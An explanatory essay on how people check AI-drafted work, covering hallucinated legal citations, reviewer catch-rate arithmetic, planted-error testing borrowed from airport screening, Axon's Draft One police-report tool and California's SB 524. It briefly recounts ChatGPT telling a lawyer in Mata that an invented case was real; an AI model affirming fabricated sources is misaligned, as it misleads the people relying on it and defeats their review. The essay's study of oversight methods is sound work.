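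Callouts transfer well to document review if the reviewer writes them down. Writing "citations checked" is as uninformative as answering "set" to a checklist item. An entry with the page number and a brief summary of what the court decided there is hard to write without opening the case.

Challenging an AI tool does not work like a callout to the pilot flying, who has trained to correct the deviation. The tool might replace one invented case with another, or respond that the first is real, as ChatGPT did to Schwartz in *Mata*. Because that response also needs checking, the reviewer should address the challenge to the person who prompted the AI, and check any replacement citation from the beginning. Pilots also learn to notice when the other has stopped checking, but the tool won't do this for the reviewer.

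It is easier to give a reviewer the authority to intervene than to give it to a PM, because a reviewer only has to hold back a document, while a PM who takes the controls has to fly the aircraft. Low rank can make it hard for a reviewer to use that authority, as it did for the junior attorney and the paralegal who checked Rollo's brief in Delaware. A written rule that nothing goes to court without the reviewer's release would help, particularly if the filing software enforced it.

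A document reviewer can usually take a break or spend an hour on one doubtful case, which removes much of what makes a pilot's job hard. But people tend to put off work that can wait until the last hour before the deadline, so the reviewer needs protected time as much as a flight crew does below 10,000 feet.

For most documents, the pilot monitoring role becomes a well-organised verification duty. Early intervention is the part of monitoring worth keeping. A reviewer who checks the AI's list of cases before it drafts the argument can remove a bad case in a minute. Once three pages depend on that case, the drafter will tend to keep it.

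### The arithmetic of one brief

If an AI-drafted brief has 40 citations and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, it contains two errors on average. The table shows what errors would remain after different reviews if errors occur independently.

| Review | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 87% |
| One reviewer who catches 75% | 0.5 | 40% |
| A second reviewer, fully independent, who also catches 75% | 0.125 | 12% |
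| A second reviewer who finds 30% of what the first missed | 0.35 | 30% |

A 75% catch rate would be excellent compared with most experiments on people checking AI drafts, but two in five briefs would still go to court with a bad citation.

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. The errors that get past a first reviewer tend to be harder to find, and a colleague with the same habits and database will tend to miss them too. At five minutes a citation, the second check takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Each extra error found takes about 9 hours of work if the second reviewer is independent, and about 22 hours if not. A firm that pays for a second review should therefore make it as independent as it can, by giving the second reviewer a copy without the first reviewer's notes and having them use a different database.

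Now suppose a better AI tool gets only 0.2% of its citations wrong. The average brief then contains 0.08 wrong citations, so the reviewer encounters one about every 12 briefs, or 500 citations. At five minutes per citation, the reviewer spends roughly 42 hours checking citations for each error. At that rate the low-prevalence effect is likely to set in, and the reviewer may start to skip citations that seem familiar.

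The briefs would still be much better than before. Even if the catch rate fell to 40%, only 0.048 errors per brief would remain, about a tenth of what the careful reviewer left at the higher error rate. But nobody could tell whether the reviewer was still checking. Someone who reviews 24 such briefs a year and catches 75% of errors has about a one-in-four chance of finding nothing all year, which is the same result as signing every brief unread.

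### Planted errors

Airports have the same difficulty with baggage screeners, who may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that the machine gives screeners feedback when they find a planted image, miss one, or raise an alarm over a bag that has none.

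Planting images makes targets less rare and gives each screener a score. The evidence is better for the second use. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the system was recording their answers.

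The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A screener needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That level is good enough for a rough sorting. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8 and ideally over 0.9. A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

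r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Starting from 0.7 at 100 images, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes nearly 390.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in those tests. An earlier study by other researchers, with a much smaller sample, had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

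It is less clear that planting errors keeps people alert. The airport planted images throughout, so there was no comparison with screeners who never saw one, and results from laboratories and breast screening are mixed. An employer should plant errors mainly to measure how well people check, rather than to keep them alert.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and found about a third unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may get good scores without getting any better at finding weapons. A law firm that planted obviously fake cases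 would have the same problem. It would do better to copy errors from real sanctions decisions, including citations to genuine cases that don't support the claim.

### How much a score can tell an employer

A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 91%, so the reviewer may be missing about half the errors or fewer than one in ten. Finding 75 of 100 narrows the interval to about 65% to 83%, but few reviewers will ever see that many planted errors. At one planted error per brief and 24 briefs a year, reaching 20 errors takes ten months and reaching 100 takes over four years.

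A firm can get useful figures sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Testing ten people with ten planted errors each would show fairly well how the office as a whole is doing, but not which reviewers are doing badly. Disciplining anyone over 20 results would be unfair. Employers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who queries everything will find every planted error.

The score also gives an estimate of the real errors that remain. If a reviewer finds 75% of the planted errors and three real ones in the same documents, there were probably about four real errors, so about one remains. This only works if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

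A planted case could reach a judge. In airport screening, the machine identifies the planted image and the screener examines the bag again without it. A firm should likewise plant errors only in a copy that nobody can file, keep a list of them, and tell reviewers the result as soon as they finish the check. It should also tell them in advance that it plants errors, but not when.

### Draft One and the squirrels

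Draft One, a widely promoted AI writing tool made by the police equipment company Axon, already has planted errors built in. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a police report, by default in the first person. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use AI for this work.

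Reviewing officers have an advantage over most lawyers, because they were usually there. They can compare the draft with their own memory as well as with the recording. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several features meant to make sure that they do:

- **A signature.** Officers must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe that it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy.
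- **Gaps.** The draft has bracketed placeholders where the recording lacked information, and officers can't submit the report until they have dealt with them.
- **Obvious errors.** A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of highly trained squirrels. The officer must remove them before submitting the report.
- **Minimum changes.** A department can require or recommend that officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words.

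Departments rely most on the officer's signature. The City of Boulder, for example, acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes and points to the officer's review and sign-off as the protection. Axon's log lists this step as signing a "liability disclosure", which is a fair description because the signature establishes who is responsible for the report but doesn't show that anyone checked it. Officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the program prompts them to sign.

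The absurd sentences about squirrels would catch an officer who doesn't read the draft at all. They can't show whether an officer would notice a remark attributed to the wrong person, because an officer can spot them without remembering the incident. And since the program blocks the report until every absurd sentence is gone, all officers end up with a perfect record. To measure how many errors officers catch, a department would need to insert plausible ones and count those each officer finds unaided. The program would still need to block the report until all the inserted errors were removed.

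Few departments seem to want the feature. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it."

The minimum-change rule is worse because it measures how much an officer edits rather than whether the officer corrects errors. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, so an officer with a 400-word draft could meet the 10% threshold by cutting three sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate has to make pointless edits. The rule would also have passed some of the doctors in Biro's study who edited a reply without fixing its error.

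### What critics say about AI-drafted reports

Stanley's most important objection is that AI drafting destroys evidence. An officer's memory and a camera recording are separate accounts of an incident. A report that summarizes the recording preserves only the recording's account, and reading it may change what the officer remembers. The officer's memory, which was the main thing that made the officer a good reviewer, would then no longer be an independent source.

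He suggests that officers dictate their own account, with software to transcribe and tidy it, and that departments keep the audio. Draft One can now work from an officer's narration alone, which meets half of this proposal. But Axon doesn't store the narration, so nobody can later compare it with the report. According to the guide, people in new user roles can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't view the video unless an administrator allows it. An officer without that permission couldn't check the draft against the video.

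The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, focused on record-keeping in its 2025 investigation. At the time, Draft One deleted its draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, so supervisors couldn't tell which words came from the officer or whether the officer had corrected anything. An Axon manager said the deletion was "by design", because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon also told one department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

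Some police departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. EFF found that departments could do so when each report ended with a plain disclosure, because staff could search for the words "Draft One". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports that way, while the police in Lafayette, Indiana, which didn't require the disclosure, found none. Disclosure does little to make a lawyer check a brief, but it at least let auditors count the AI-assisted police reports.

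Axon defends the quality of the reports. Police Magazine describes a company study in which 24 experts compared reports without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. The AI-assisted reports did as well or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. That list does not include accuracy, which an officer's review is supposed to protect. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) objects that nothing suggests the tool makes reports better. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one department which found that officers with the tool wrote their reports no faster, so even the time saving is uncertain.

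By default, Draft One doesn't work for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest. Axon executives said in 2024 that departments were rapidly turning those restrictions off. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

### California's law on AI-written reports

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every police agency to have a policy under which AI-assisted reports name the program and state prominently that AI wrote them fully or partly. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report,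 along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

The disclosure and the signature resemble the court rules for lawyers and have the same weaknesses. Keeping the first draft is more valuable because, as EFF notes, judges, defence lawyers and auditors can then see which parts of a report the officer wrote.

They could also measure how well officers check. Zhao and colleagues couldn't calculate a catch rate for scientific papers because nobody had kept the drafts. A California auditor could take a random sample of first drafts, compare each with the recording, mark the errors, and count how many remained in the signed report. This would give a catch rate for real errors in ordinary work, so nobody would need to plant any. The comparison would miss some errors, since a camera doesn't record everything an officer sees.

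The law requires agencies to keep the drafts but not to compare them with anything. After the law passed, Axon added a setting for keeping drafts, which is off by default. The company already has its own programme for comparing drafts with submitted reports. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) explains that a language model removes personal details and summarises the officer's changes so that Axon can improve the product. Those summaries show what officers changed, but someone would have to listen to the recording to find out what they missed.

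### Letting software do the monitoring

When autopilots were new, some specialists suggested that computers should monitor pilots instead of the other way round. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* revives the idea and points out that spelling and grammar checkers already work this way. For citations, software would check that each case exists and each quotation is accurate, and a person would judge whether the case supports the claim.

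A program searches for the fortieth citation as thoroughly as the first, however rare errors are. It also gives the reviewer more time to read, since they no longer have to type case names into a database. Such tools are already available, including PelAIkan, which Charlotin developed from his database of court decisions.

The checker has to check the document against a source that the drafting tool didn't write. Charlotin records an Indiana case in which a man without a lawyer got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index" to support his citations, but the index contained further hallucinations. A program that asks a language model whether a case is real would repeat Schwartz's mistake on a larger scale.

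Because a database can lack a genuine case, the checking program should report what it found, such as "no case at this citation" or "quotation not on the cited page", much as a PM calls out a deviation. A person can act on either report, whereas a red or green mark would hide how the program reached its result.

An existence check also misses many errors. Of 50 decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025 in Charlotin's database, 11 list no invented source, only errors such as misquoted or misdescribed sources. Another 21 list both an invented source and errors of that kind. A lawyer who stopped after the existence check would have removed the invented sources from those 21 filings but left the other errors. Required hyperlinks have the same limit.

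More capable checkers also compare the claim with the source, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 raised more false alarms than correct ones. These tools will improve and are already worth running as an extra check, but they can't yet replace the human reviewer. A checker that uses the same model that wrote the draft may well misread a case in the same way.

The worst risk is that the person relaxes, as the students in Skitka's study did when they had an aid. Suppose a brief has one invented case and one misdescribed case. A reviewer working alone who catches 75% of each leaves 0.5 errors on average. Now add a software checker that catches 95% of invented cases. If the reviewer leaves those to the software and, reassured by it, catches only half of the misdescribed ones, an average of 0.55 errors remain, slightly more than before. These figures are made up, but they show how a good checker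 could fail to improve the finished brief.

A firm can guard against this by having the reviewer read the cited passage and write down what the court decided before seeing either the software's assessment or the sentence in the brief. If the note doesn't match the sentence, the reviewer has found a problem that searching for the case's name would not have revealed.
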